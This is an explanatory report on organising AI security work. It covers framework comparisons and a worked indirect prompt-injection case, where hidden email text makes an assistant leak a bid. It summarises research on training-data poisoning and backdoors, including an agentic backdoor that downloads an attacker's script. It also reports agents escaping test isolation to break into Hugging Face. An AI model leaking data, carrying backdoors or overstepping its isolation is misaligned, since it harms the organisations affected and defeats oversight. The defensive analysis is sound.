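At the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington in September 2026, government and industry leaders warned that simple failures still do the most damage. Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's Cyber Division, predicts that the measures that would have prevented yesterday's attacks will also prevent those of the next 18 months (Geller, 2026, *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*). Geller lists identity management, perimeter monitoring and strong multi-factor authentication among the core practices. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had given similar advice, telling organisations to get the basics right and act quickly (quoted in The Trucker, *Cybersecurity in the freight industry*).

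This advice was tested the following month, which some commentators called "Black October" because of its many AI-driven attacks and newly disclosed flaws. According to Silicon Prairies' *The World's Biggest Hacking Target is Still "123456"*, the worst involved PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. The NSA told organisations that couldn't patch two PHP flaws to take their systems offline, and the Internet Archive went down. In Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe*, security staff say AI was finding flaws faster than many organisations could patch them.

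Yet that same month a hacker took 8.8 million records from Denmark's population registry, and claimed to have got in through a contractor's account with the password "123456". Patching and decent passwords were still the right defences in October, but teams could no longer assume they would have time to patch, at least for PHP. In MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*, Rocky Campione, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, was still urging federal agencies in December to concentrate on good cyber hygiene.

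These warnings mostly concern attackers who use AI against ordinary systems, so they are little help in protecting a company's own AI assistant. They still matter when deciding whether to create a separate AI security team, because staff are limited. If a company with six security engineers moves two of them to a new AI team, slower patching may hurt it more than the new team helps. The warnings matter less for a company whose agents can already spend money or delete records.

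### The dispute between safety and cybersecurity people

Much of the public argument about separation has become mixed up with a dispute over AI safety. Booth's TIME article *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (2026) describes the two communities clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe. Lin and colleagues explain that safety research developed separately from cybersecurity and originally concentrated on the long-term control of AI with human-level abilities.

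The disagreement sharpened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Many safety researchers regard this as a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what people want. If they are right, such incidents will get worse as models become more capable. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, said the breach had helped persuade him to speak out. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead who stayed at the company, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

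Many security practitioners see AI security as a familiar problem that moves faster. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents. He concedes that alignment looks much harder than his own work, and suggests starting with better security, which is more attainable. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for companies, is less confident in existing practice. Defenders developed it against people, who have to sleep, and she thinks a large group of coordinated agents will find a way in at some point.

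Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents has shifted. In July it attributed three break-ins by its Claude models mainly to operational failures in the test setup. In September, after finding a fourth, it placed more emphasis on alignment. It said the faulty setup had made the break-ins possible, but the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to go ahead.

The two explanations are compatible, and the more extreme claims on each side go beyond the evidence. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), former officials and security experts challenge several predictions of disaster. Coxon had said that people couldn't unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that such models need specialised machines that are in effect supercomputers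 and exist only in data centres. That is a good answer to the claim about copying, but it doesn't address an agent that does damage over the internet while its model stays in the data centre, as happened at Hugging Face.

Ciaran Martin, former head of the NCSC, rejected a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the attack would work, how the swarm would persist or how it would escape law enforcement. This objection shows that the warning lacks support, but not that such an attack is impossible.

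Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a middle position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with the security side that known controls would have prevented the Hugging Face breach and that OpenAI didn't use them. But they argue that 30-year-old methods won't be enough, because agents keep improving and people will have to develop new ways to contain them. They call this work AI control, meaning measures outside the model that limit what it can do. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment.

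The two explanations call for different repairs by different people. If the cause was alignment, researchers should retrain the model, and if it was weak isolation, security engineers should fix the network. A laboratory can do both, but a company that rents its model from one can't fundamentally retrain it, so nearly all its options are security measures, whichever explanation is right.

### Knowledge, teams and institutions

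The arguments on both sides look different when applied to each decision in turn:

| Argument | Distinct knowledge | Distinct team | Distinct institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team owns some controls | Little bearing | Someone must own them, but an existing team could | Little bearing |
| Security staff lack AI skills | For | For, if hiring and training aren't enough | For specialist training only |
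| Nobody can fully close some flaws | For | Weak, since security teams already manage such flaws | For different disclosure rules, and perhaps a separate centre |
| Attackers take the weakest link | Testers need both kinds | Against teams that work apart | Against, since one attack may use both kinds of flaw |
| Security absorbed the cloud and devices | Compatible with it | Against | Against |
| Ordinary failures do more damage | Little bearing | Against taking staff from routine work | Little bearing |

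Hardly anyone disputes that security teams need to know about AI. Even Sinha and colleagues, the clearest opponents of separation, think cyber teams currently lack AI expertise and should gain it. How much expertise a company needs depends on what it does. An engineer who already understands permissions can probably learn fairly quickly why a harness should switch off the refund tool after reading a stranger's text. Checking whether someone has planted a backdoor in a training set requires much deeper expertise.

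Whether AI security needs a separate team is harder to settle, partly because the opponents of separation demand less than they seem to. Sinha and colleagues accept either a cyber team with added AI expertise or an AI team with added cybersecurity expertise. Their weakest-link argument rules out testers who examine only the model, but it allows for a dedicated team that tests the whole system. Similarly, a company could address SC Media's complaint about unowned controls without creating a separate team, by giving an existing team new tools and a clear responsibility.

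A dedicated team makes most sense in an organisation that trains its own models. Someone there has to check training data for tampering and protect the weights, which may be enough work for several specialists. A company that adds a rented model to its website has less AI-specific work, mainly limiting the model's tools and reviewing what it does with them. It can probably manage with one named person in the security department who has the authority to delay a release. Kapoor and Narayanan think control should become both a job of its own and part of every job, as cybersecurity did. A small company could make control part of every job even if it couldn't afford a dedicated role.

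The main argument for separate institutions concerns the disclosure of vulnerabilities. Sinha and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to extract training data from a model and reported it to OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues blame poor coordination and want AI companies to take part properly in the existing disclosure system. Supporters of a new centre could cite the same example, since specialists might have recognised that other developers' models were likely to share the flaw and warned those developers.

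However, a separate centre would cause problems whenever an attack combined the two kinds of flaw. Suppose a prompt injection reaches a database only because the database tool has an ordinary coding error. A researcher who found this attack would have to report it to both centres, and each might wait for the other to act. Standards can also fragment. Rob van der Veer, who works on AI security standards, told Goldman (2026) that aligning guidance across initiatives gives practitioners a clearer path.

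Existing institutions could meet many of the demands by changing their rules. Sinha and colleagues suggest allowing longer disclosure timelines for flaws without a fix, coordinating among more of the affected parties, and treating an unpatchable AI flaw as a class with many individual instances. Changing the rules seems a better first step than creating a new centre, because it keeps mixed reports in one place. It would fail if the existing centres couldn't recruit people who understand the models, or if AI companies refused to cooperate with them.

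### Where governments and companies put the work

Governments have mixed these arrangements. NIST built its Cyber AI Profile on its general Cybersecurity Framework, but it also has a specialised AI centre. Salour (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity Newsletter June 2026* that the centre announced plans in May 2026 to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI for cybersecurity risks before release. In the United Kingdom, the warning that prompt injection may never go away came from the NCSC, the general cybersecurity agency, and was written by someone who works on computing platforms.

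Companies also divide the work differently, although public job titles are only a rough guide to how they do so. At Amazon Web Services, the head of the team that responds to customers' security incidents gave the advice on preparing AI applications for incidents. Tencent's Zhuque Lab combined tests of ordinary software and of model behaviour in one scanner, which is close to what Sinha and colleagues recommend. Anthropic employs alignment researchers, and the changes in its account of its own break-ins suggest why a laboratory needs them to work with the people who configure the test machines.

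The US government's newest body is even more separate from conventional cybersecurity. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, civil society and the operators of critical infrastructure. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reports that CISA has no visible role in the project, even though working with those operators is a large part of its job. A few weeks earlier, Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, made a similar complaint about a briefing for senators on the dangers of AI. The speakers included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, but cybersecurity, forensics and incident response were not represented.

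## How the work is divided into four areas

After a company decides who is responsible for AI security, it still has to divide up the work. Published frameworks divide the field in at least six ways, which are easier to compare when applied to a particular incident.

Suppose an engineering firm gives its staff an assistant that can read their mail, search the company's files and send messages. A sales manager asks it to summarise her new mail. One message comes from a stranger who claims to be a supplier. It contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the firm's latest bid for a bridge contract and send it to an outside address. The harness pastes the message into the prompt. The model produces a request to search for the bid and then a request to email it. The harness carries out both with the manager's permissions, and the summary she reads doesn't mention the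 bid.

### Six ways to divide the field

NIST publishes two of the frameworks. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) uses the six functions of the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework, while *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), also known as NIST AI 100-2, classifies attacks. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), or EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, follows an AI system from design to retirement. OWASP's list for LLM applications covers common flaws. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, arranges its ATLAS catalogue by the attacker's tactics. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel (2025), starts from assets, the things an attacker might want to read or change.

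| Framework | Divides by | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | Security function | Govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Type of attack | Availability violations, integrity violations, privacy compromises, misuse (for generative AI only), supply chain attacks |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Life cycle | Design, development, deployment, maintenance, end of life |
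| OWASP list (2025) | Flaw | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, supply chain, data and model poisoning, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, vector and embedding weaknesses, misinformation, unbounded consumption |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's tactic | Stages of an attack, including reconnaissance, initial access, access to the model, preparing the attack, exfiltration and impact |
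| Intel's approach | Asset | Inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, validation criteria, validation results, hyperparameters (settings that developers choose, such as the learning rate) |

The Cyber AI Profile suits a manager who already runs a security programme on NIST's Framework. Its tables list the Framework's outcomes, with considerations for AI and a proposed priority from 1 to 3 for each, as Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains. The engineering firm would find advice on file access under "protect" and on noticing the unusual email under "detect". The Profile describes the results to achieve but not how to achieve them, and NIST is writing a separate series on which controls to use. The Profile is still a preliminary draft, and the fuller version NIST planned for 2026 doesn't seem to have appeared.

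NIST AI 100-2 is better for naming an attack precisely. It classifies the stranger's message as an "indirect prompt injection" and gives that type of attack an identifier, so two companies that report one can tell they are counting the same thing. The attack is listed under availability, integrity and privacy because it can compromise any of the three. Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and what the attacker can do and knows. They describe defences against each type and the limits of those defences, which helps a tester decide what to try. They don't cover failures that involve no attacker. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor that concentrates on agents and indexes attacks on them separately.

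A project manager would probably get more from ETSI's standard, because it covers what to do at each stage. It has 13 principles, which an earlier version broke down into 72 that a company could track separately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223* describes a design phase that includes staff training and an analysis of likely threats. That would have been the easiest time for the firm to ask whether an assistant that reads strangers' mail should also be able to send files. The end-of-life phase is easy to forget, but a retired assistant may leave behind stored conversations and working passwords.

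*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body, EVS, summarizes the ETSI standard and defines AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. The entry doesn't argue for this definition, but the definition lets a company adopt the standard without setting up a new department.

OWASP's list is short enough for a developer to check an application against it in an afternoon, but its categories overlap. In the email incident, the method was prompt injection, it worked because the assistant had excessive agency (it could do more than the task required), and the damage was the disclosure of sensitive information. A team that counts incidents by OWASP category may count this one three times.

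ATLAS puts the stages of an attack in order, which helps a defender look for places to interrupt it. The stranger had to find the manager's address, get his text into the prompt, have the assistant collect the bid and get it out of the firm. MITRE took most of the tactics from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary systems, so analysts can use ATLAS to describe an attack that begins with a stolen password and ends with a stolen model. Companies also use the ATLAS vocabulary to share intelligence.

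Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that frameworks like ATLAS make defenders start again with every new attack. Each time, the defender has to check whether an attacker could carry out each step against the product, and needs to see inside every system involved. They propose examining the product once and recording what each weakness would let an attacker do to each asset. To do this, they expand confidentiality, integrity and availability into nine capabilities. One, for instance, is reading all of an asset, and another is inferring something about it from how people use it.

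In the email incident, the stranger had complete control over one message. That message was part of the model's input, so he could contribute to the input but couldn't read or replace the rest of it. This let him influence the output, which included requests to use tools. The firm could reuse this analysis for a hostile calendar invitation or a doctored web page, since both also contribute to the input. The eight asset types don't include the assistant's credentials, so the firm would have to cover those in its ordinary threat model, which the method is meant to extend.

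### Dividing by the work people do

None of these frameworks covers how to assign staff. Dealing with one prompt injection can require a change to file permissions, a test, a warning from another company and an alert, and different people usually handle each one. The four areas described earlier as parts of conventional security divide the field by type of work, and people in each area try to answer a different question.

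| Area | Question | Inputs | Outputs | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data security | What must we protect? | Inventories of training data, company files, prompts and weights; records of where data came from | Labels, access rules, limits on how long to keep data | Data governance or privacy team, with the engineers who build the datasets |
| Vulnerability management | What is weak? | System designs, lists of software components, test results, reports from outside researchers | A ranked list of flaws; fixes, workarounds and risks that someone has agreed to accept | Product or application security team, often with a red team |
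| Threat intelligence | Who attacks, and how? | Reports of attacks elsewhere, captured messages and files, shared feeds | Descriptions of attackers and methods, indicators of compromise, suggestions for tests and alerts | Threat intelligence analysts, or an outside supplier |
| Monitoring | What is happening now? | Telemetry, the records a running system produces, such as prompts, tool calls and sign-ins | Alerts, and evidence for investigators | Security operations centre, with the engineers who run the AI product |

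Who owns each area varies a good deal, and in a small company one person may do all four jobs. The division is still useful there because the jobs have different timetables. Most data security and vulnerability management work happens before a launch and after each change to the system. Monitoring is continuous, and the timing of threat intelligence work depends on when other people get attacked and are willing to talk about it.

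The four areas don't match NIST's functions one to one. The Framework puts data security under "protect" and monitoring under "detect", while finding weaknesses and collecting threat intelligence both come under "identify". "Respond" and "recover" have no area of their own, because responders draw on all four areas.

### The email incident, area by area

Months before the launch, data security staff could have known that the bid was confidential and that the assistant could open every file the manager could. They could have kept confidential files out of the assistant's search. They could also have set the mail system to block any file labelled confidential from leaving the firm. Both measures work even if nobody recognises the attack. But the first prevents the assistant from helping the manager with her bids, which she may want, and the second fails if the model copies the bid's text into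 the body of the message, because the label is attached only to the file.

Before the launch, testers could also have sent messages like the stranger's to a test account and counted how many succeeded. Even if none did, they would have seen from the design that the assistant could read outsiders' mail, open private files and write to outsiders, all in one session. The practical repair is to have the harness require the user's approval for any message to a new address once the assistant has read mail from outside. The manager had asked only for a summary, so she would probably have refused approval.

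Threat intelligence analysts could have known about the attack only if someone else had already suffered a similar one. Suppose a rival firm had received such a message in the spring and reported it to an industry group. The address in that report would probably have been out of date by Tuesday, but testers would still have known from the description of the attacker's method to try hidden text in emails, and monitoring staff would have known to watch for bids going to unfamiliar addresses. The analysts couldn't have stopped the leak themselves, because they depended on colleagues to act on the report.

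On Tuesday morning the firm's records would show a request for a summary, a search for a bid, and an email with an attachment to an address nobody at the firm had written to before. Each event looks innocent on its own, but together they are suspicious because summarising mail doesn't require sending any. Monitoring staff would need the harness's own records to connect the events, because conventional monitoring may miss prompt injection, as ExecutiveGov reports from NIST's workshop on AI incidents.

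Timing limits what monitoring can achieve. If the alert comes ten seconds after the email is sent, the bid has already leaked. The firm could have the harness hold suspicious messages until a check finishes, but the check then becomes a preventive control, and every false alarm delays someone's mail. A late alert still lets staff search other inboxes for the stranger's message and delete it before anyone else asks for a summary.

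After the incident, each area has new information for the others. Data security staff work out what the bid contained and which clients the firm may have to inform. Testers add the message to their collection and check whether other assistants in the firm have the same weakness. Analysts remove the confidential details and send a description to the industry group, where it may help other firms as the spring report could have helped this one.

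Data security staff or testers could have prevented this leak without knowing anything about the attacker, which is a good reason to start with their work for an assistant of this kind. But that order doesn't suit every case. If the model had come with a backdoor, the testers would probably have missed it, and strange behaviour in operation might have been the first sign.

### Work that no single area covers

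Because the assistant sent the bid from the manager's account, the mail server's log would show her as the sender, and an investigator might first suspect her. Data security staff decide which files she may open, and monitoring staff watch her sign-ins, but neither group necessarily decides what software may do in her name. In October 2026 NIST published ten design principles for this problem of agent identity and permissions. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles give each agent its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

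Under these principles, the assistant could have had permission to read mail for the few seconds the summary took, but not to send any. But NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.

In most companies the obvious owner is the team that already manages staff accounts, but it needs help from the other areas. In a TechRadar opinion piece, a security company's co-founder complains that the US agencies' October guidance on AI agents lists the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor but leaves out identity. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but the email incident supports his point. Access records at the file store and mail server would be evidence written by those systems rather than by the agent.

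Supplier risk arises in all four areas. The engineering firm probably bought its assistant, and the seller may rent the model from another company. The firm needs to know what data the supplier keeps, how quickly it fixes flaws, whether it warns customers about attacks on others, and which logs it will share. The firm has to get commitments on these points into the contract before signing, which usually involves the purchasing and legal departments. Participants in the NIST workshop wanted stronger contract terms on reporting incidents, and MeriTalk reports that they also stressed clear responsibilities across vendors.

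A customer often can't inspect a supplier's system. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend that the customer write down and justify its assumptions about each outside component. For example, it might assume that nobody outside the supplier can change the assistant's standing instructions. Writing this down helps the customer see which of its own controls would fail if the assumption were false, and gives it a specific question to ask the supplier.

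Misuse by legitimate users is harder to assign. Suppose the sales manager is about to join a competitor and asks the assistant to collect every bid from the past five years. She has permission to open each file, and the assistant works as designed, so there may be no flaw to fix. Monitoring staff might notice the volume, but lawyers and the personnel department help decide whether they may examine an employee's requests. Many large companies have an insider-risk team for such cases. The users of a public chatbot, however, are strangers who may want help with fraud or malicious code. A trust and safety team usually deals with them by setting rules for acceptable use and closing accounts. NIST AI 100-2 gives misuse of generative AI its own category, so testers and trust and safety staff can use the same name for it.

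Governance means deciding who is responsible, how much risk is acceptable and who can delay a launch. It takes up about 20 of the 72 pages of tables in the Cyber AI Profile, more than any other function, partly because the general Framework already lists many governance outcomes. It sits outside the four areas because otherwise the people who run them would set the standard for their own work. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to tolerate, because that depends on the organisation and the use. At the engineering firm, testers might report that 3% of hostile messages get past the assistant's defences. Whoever is responsible for the product then has to decide whether the time the assistant saves is worth that risk, and whether it needs to send mail to strangers.

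## Protecting training data, prompts and model weights

The engineering firm can label its bridge bid confidential, which blocks anyone outside the sales team from opening it in the file store. But if the firm trains a model on its past bids to draft better ones, the model may reveal the bid's price to any employee who asks the right question. The file store's access controls can't prevent this, because the employee never opens the file. The firm also can't label the price inside the model, because training spreads information from all the bids across the same weights.

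The firm therefore has to decide who may see a file before training a model on it. It also has to protect the data's integrity as much as its secrecy. A few hundred false records in a training set can change what a model does for everyone who types a certain phrase, whereas a false record in an ordinary database gives a wrong answer to the people who look it up.

| Stage | Threats | Controls | Limits |
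|---|---|---|---|
| Collection and training | Poisoned documents; private text that the model memorises | Provenance records, signatures, filters, differential privacy | Harmful text can look ordinary; privacy costs accuracy |
| Retrieval at run time | Passages from files the user may not open | A permission check on each search | Many files have permissions that are too broad |
| Prompts and outputs | Secrets that staff send to an outside service | Masking, short retention, contract terms | Context can identify what masking hides; courts can order a provider to keep data |
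| Weights | Theft and tampering | Few copies, limits on outgoing traffic, encryption during computation | Customers can still copy behaviour by asking questions |

In May 2025 the NSA published joint advice on these problems with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) lists ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources and record where data came from.
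2. Check with hashes that nobody has altered it.
3. Have whoever revises a dataset sign the revision.
4. Process it on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify it and control access.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Store it on certified devices.
8. Use techniques that protect privacy, such as masking.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

Most of these would suit a payroll database equally well. The agencies then examine three risks in more detail: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which real inputs gradually diverge from the training data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) urges defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice.

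### Data from the open web

Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the images separately. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys expired domains on the list and puts up different images, so developers download something the dataset's curator never saw. The NSA and its partners estimate that poisoning a dataset this way would often cost about $1,000, and in one case $60. Curators can counter this by publishing a hash of every item so that developers can discard anything that doesn't match, although developers will also lose images that a website has harmlessly resized.

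Wikipedia has a different weakness because it publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can make an edit just before a snapshot and have it copied before a volunteer reverses it. The agencies cite an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They advise randomising the order in which the snapshot covers pages, or holding edits for review before release, though reviewers will miss subtle changes that look valid.

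Ordinary web pages are harder to protect, because they change constantly and nobody holds a trusted original to compare them with. The agencies suggest believing a claim only when it appears on many sites. They advise organisations that can't vet crawled data to avoid it. Few LLM developers could follow that advice, since crawled pages make up most of their training text.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

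*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%, to poison a model. If that were true, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

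They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Half of the models, including all those in the two larger sizes, received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

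They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents weren't enough at any size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the text, as previously assumed, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

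Souly and colleagues also tested other backdoors. In one experiment, they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained the existing model on further examples) to answer harmful requests containing a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The fine-tuning result may matter more to an ordinary company, which is unlikely to train a model from scratch but may well fine-tune one on examples from an outside contractor.

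The agencies recommend adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are only a few, which fits poorly with these results. In the main experiment, the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and still learned the backdoor from the same 250 documents. Training on clean data afterwards weakened the switch to German, so the timing of the clean data may matter more than the amount.

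Making a model produce gibberish disrupts it but doesn't steal anything. Souly and colleagues didn't show that a backdoor from early training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they didn't test models above 13 billion parameters or complex behaviour such as writing insecure code. They also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker needs a crawler to collect them and several filters to let them through. Anthropic considers getting material into the training data the attacker's main difficulty, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The company calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. However, a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to search for it in hundreds of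 billions of tokens, which reduces that advantage.

### Two follow-ups from 2026

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in a training set. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in stored copies of pages, then ran the copies through the software that developers use to clean web text.

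Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for length, language and quality. Multiplying these figures gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of success, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages. An attacker who targeted only pages with comments would need to get about 6,300 comments posted, as long as the crawler visited those pages. Graf and colleagues assume that the attacker can post on every page with comments, so logins and moderators would raise the number of attempts needed.

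The result also undermines the agencies' suggestion to trust claims that appear on many sites, because software that can post thousands of comments can fake agreement. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, which removed the signal from gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of planted claims. Placing poison in advertisements didn't work at all, because their content didn't appear in the text that crawlers collect.

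*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens that included poisoned documents. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it.

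Their most effective documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a forum answer or a programmer's note on a change. Each stated as fact that the malicious command belonged with the trigger. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on the target's machines, so the attacker wouldn't need to plant anything later.

With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts with such a path, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols planted in the agent's reading material, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. It almost never issued the command without the trigger, and it did as well as an unpoisoned model on ordinary tests. The agencies suggest treating abrupt changes in accuracy as a sign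 of attack and slow ones as drift, but a backdoor like this doesn't change accuracy until someone triggers it.

The 0.1% in this experiment is roughly half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string, and the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So the figure of 250 documents applies to making a model produce nonsense, and nobody has shown that so few can reliably take over an agent.

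The two follow-ups had conflicting results on whether larger models are more at risk. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor survived better in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival and found that later training removed more of it from larger models. About 40% of the effect survived in a 65-million-parameter model, but less than 15% in a 709-million-parameter one. One possible reason is that ordinary examples of good answers can correct a general preference, but a clean dataset has nothing to correct a rule about a particular trigger. Both teams used models far smaller than today's commercial ones, so their results may not apply to those.

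A filter makes poisoning harder but can't rule it out. If it catches 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant ten times as many. The agencies call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor". They recommend recording provenance in a signed log that people can add to but not alter, with an entry for each item's source and every change. If someone finds one poisoned document, the developer can use the log to find everything else from that source and every model trained on it. But a signature only shows who supplied a document and that it hasn't changed since, so a poisoned document can have a valid signature. Hu and colleagues think the more practical defence is to check an agent's commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger was.

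### What a model remembers

Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and sometimes the easiest way to do that is to memorise the text. Models are more likely to memorise passages that appear many times, so removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation. In training-data extraction, an attacker gets the model to reproduce memorised passages. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this to ChatGPT in 2023 by asking it to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced text from its training data, including personal contact details. With about $200 of queries, they collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages.

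A membership inference attack reveals less, only whether a model was trained on a record the attacker already has. Smith and Ingram explain in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) that the attacker typically submits the record and checks the model's confidence, because models are often more confident about examples they were trained on. If a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients, confirming that someone's record was in the training set would reveal a diagnosis. Such attacks have worked well on small models trained many times on the same data, but Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that the attacks did barely better than guessing on most of the LLMs they tested, which had usually been trained on each document about once. The risk is higher for a company that fine-tunes a model repeatedly on a few thousand customer records.

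Smith and Ingram also describe model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs. Researchers have used it to recover recognisable faces from a facial recognition model.

### Differential privacy

Filters on a model's output can block passages that the developer knows to be sensitive, but an attacker can ask for a translation or for one word at a time. Differential privacy limits what the model can learn from any one record in the first place. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible resulting models,

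$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. At an epsilon of 0.1, including the record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. At 1 the factor is 2.7, and at 8 it is nearly 3,000. Delta (δ) allows for cases where this limit fails, and developers set it close to zero.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training set, and then studies the finished model. If delta is negligible, that estimate can rise to at most 52% with an epsilon of 0.1 and 73% with an epsilon of 1. With an epsilon of 8 it could reach 99.97%, so almost no privacy is guaranteed, although real attacks may fall well short of that limit.

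To train a model this way, a developer works out how each example would change the weights and caps the size of that change. The developer then adds random noise to the combined changes, which hides whether any one example was in the training data. The noise also hides rare but useful patterns, so the model becomes less accurate, and the extra calculations make training more expensive. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in 2025, has an epsilon of 2. Google said it was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

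The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one passage of 1,024 tokens. If a person's address appears in fifty passages, the guarantee for that address is much weaker, because epsilon grows in proportion to the number of records. For the same reason, differential privacy offers little guaranteed protection against poisoning. At an epsilon of 0.1 for one document, 250 poisoned documents have a combined epsilon of 25, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful limit on their effect.

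### Why deleting a record is hard

If a customer asks the web shop to erase her data, staff can delete her row in the order database and wait for the old backups to expire. If the shop also trained its assistant on her support tickets, staff can't delete them from the model in the same way, because the tickets changed the weights slightly and everything the model learned afterwards built on those changes. The agencies' advice on secure deletion covers only the drives that hold data.

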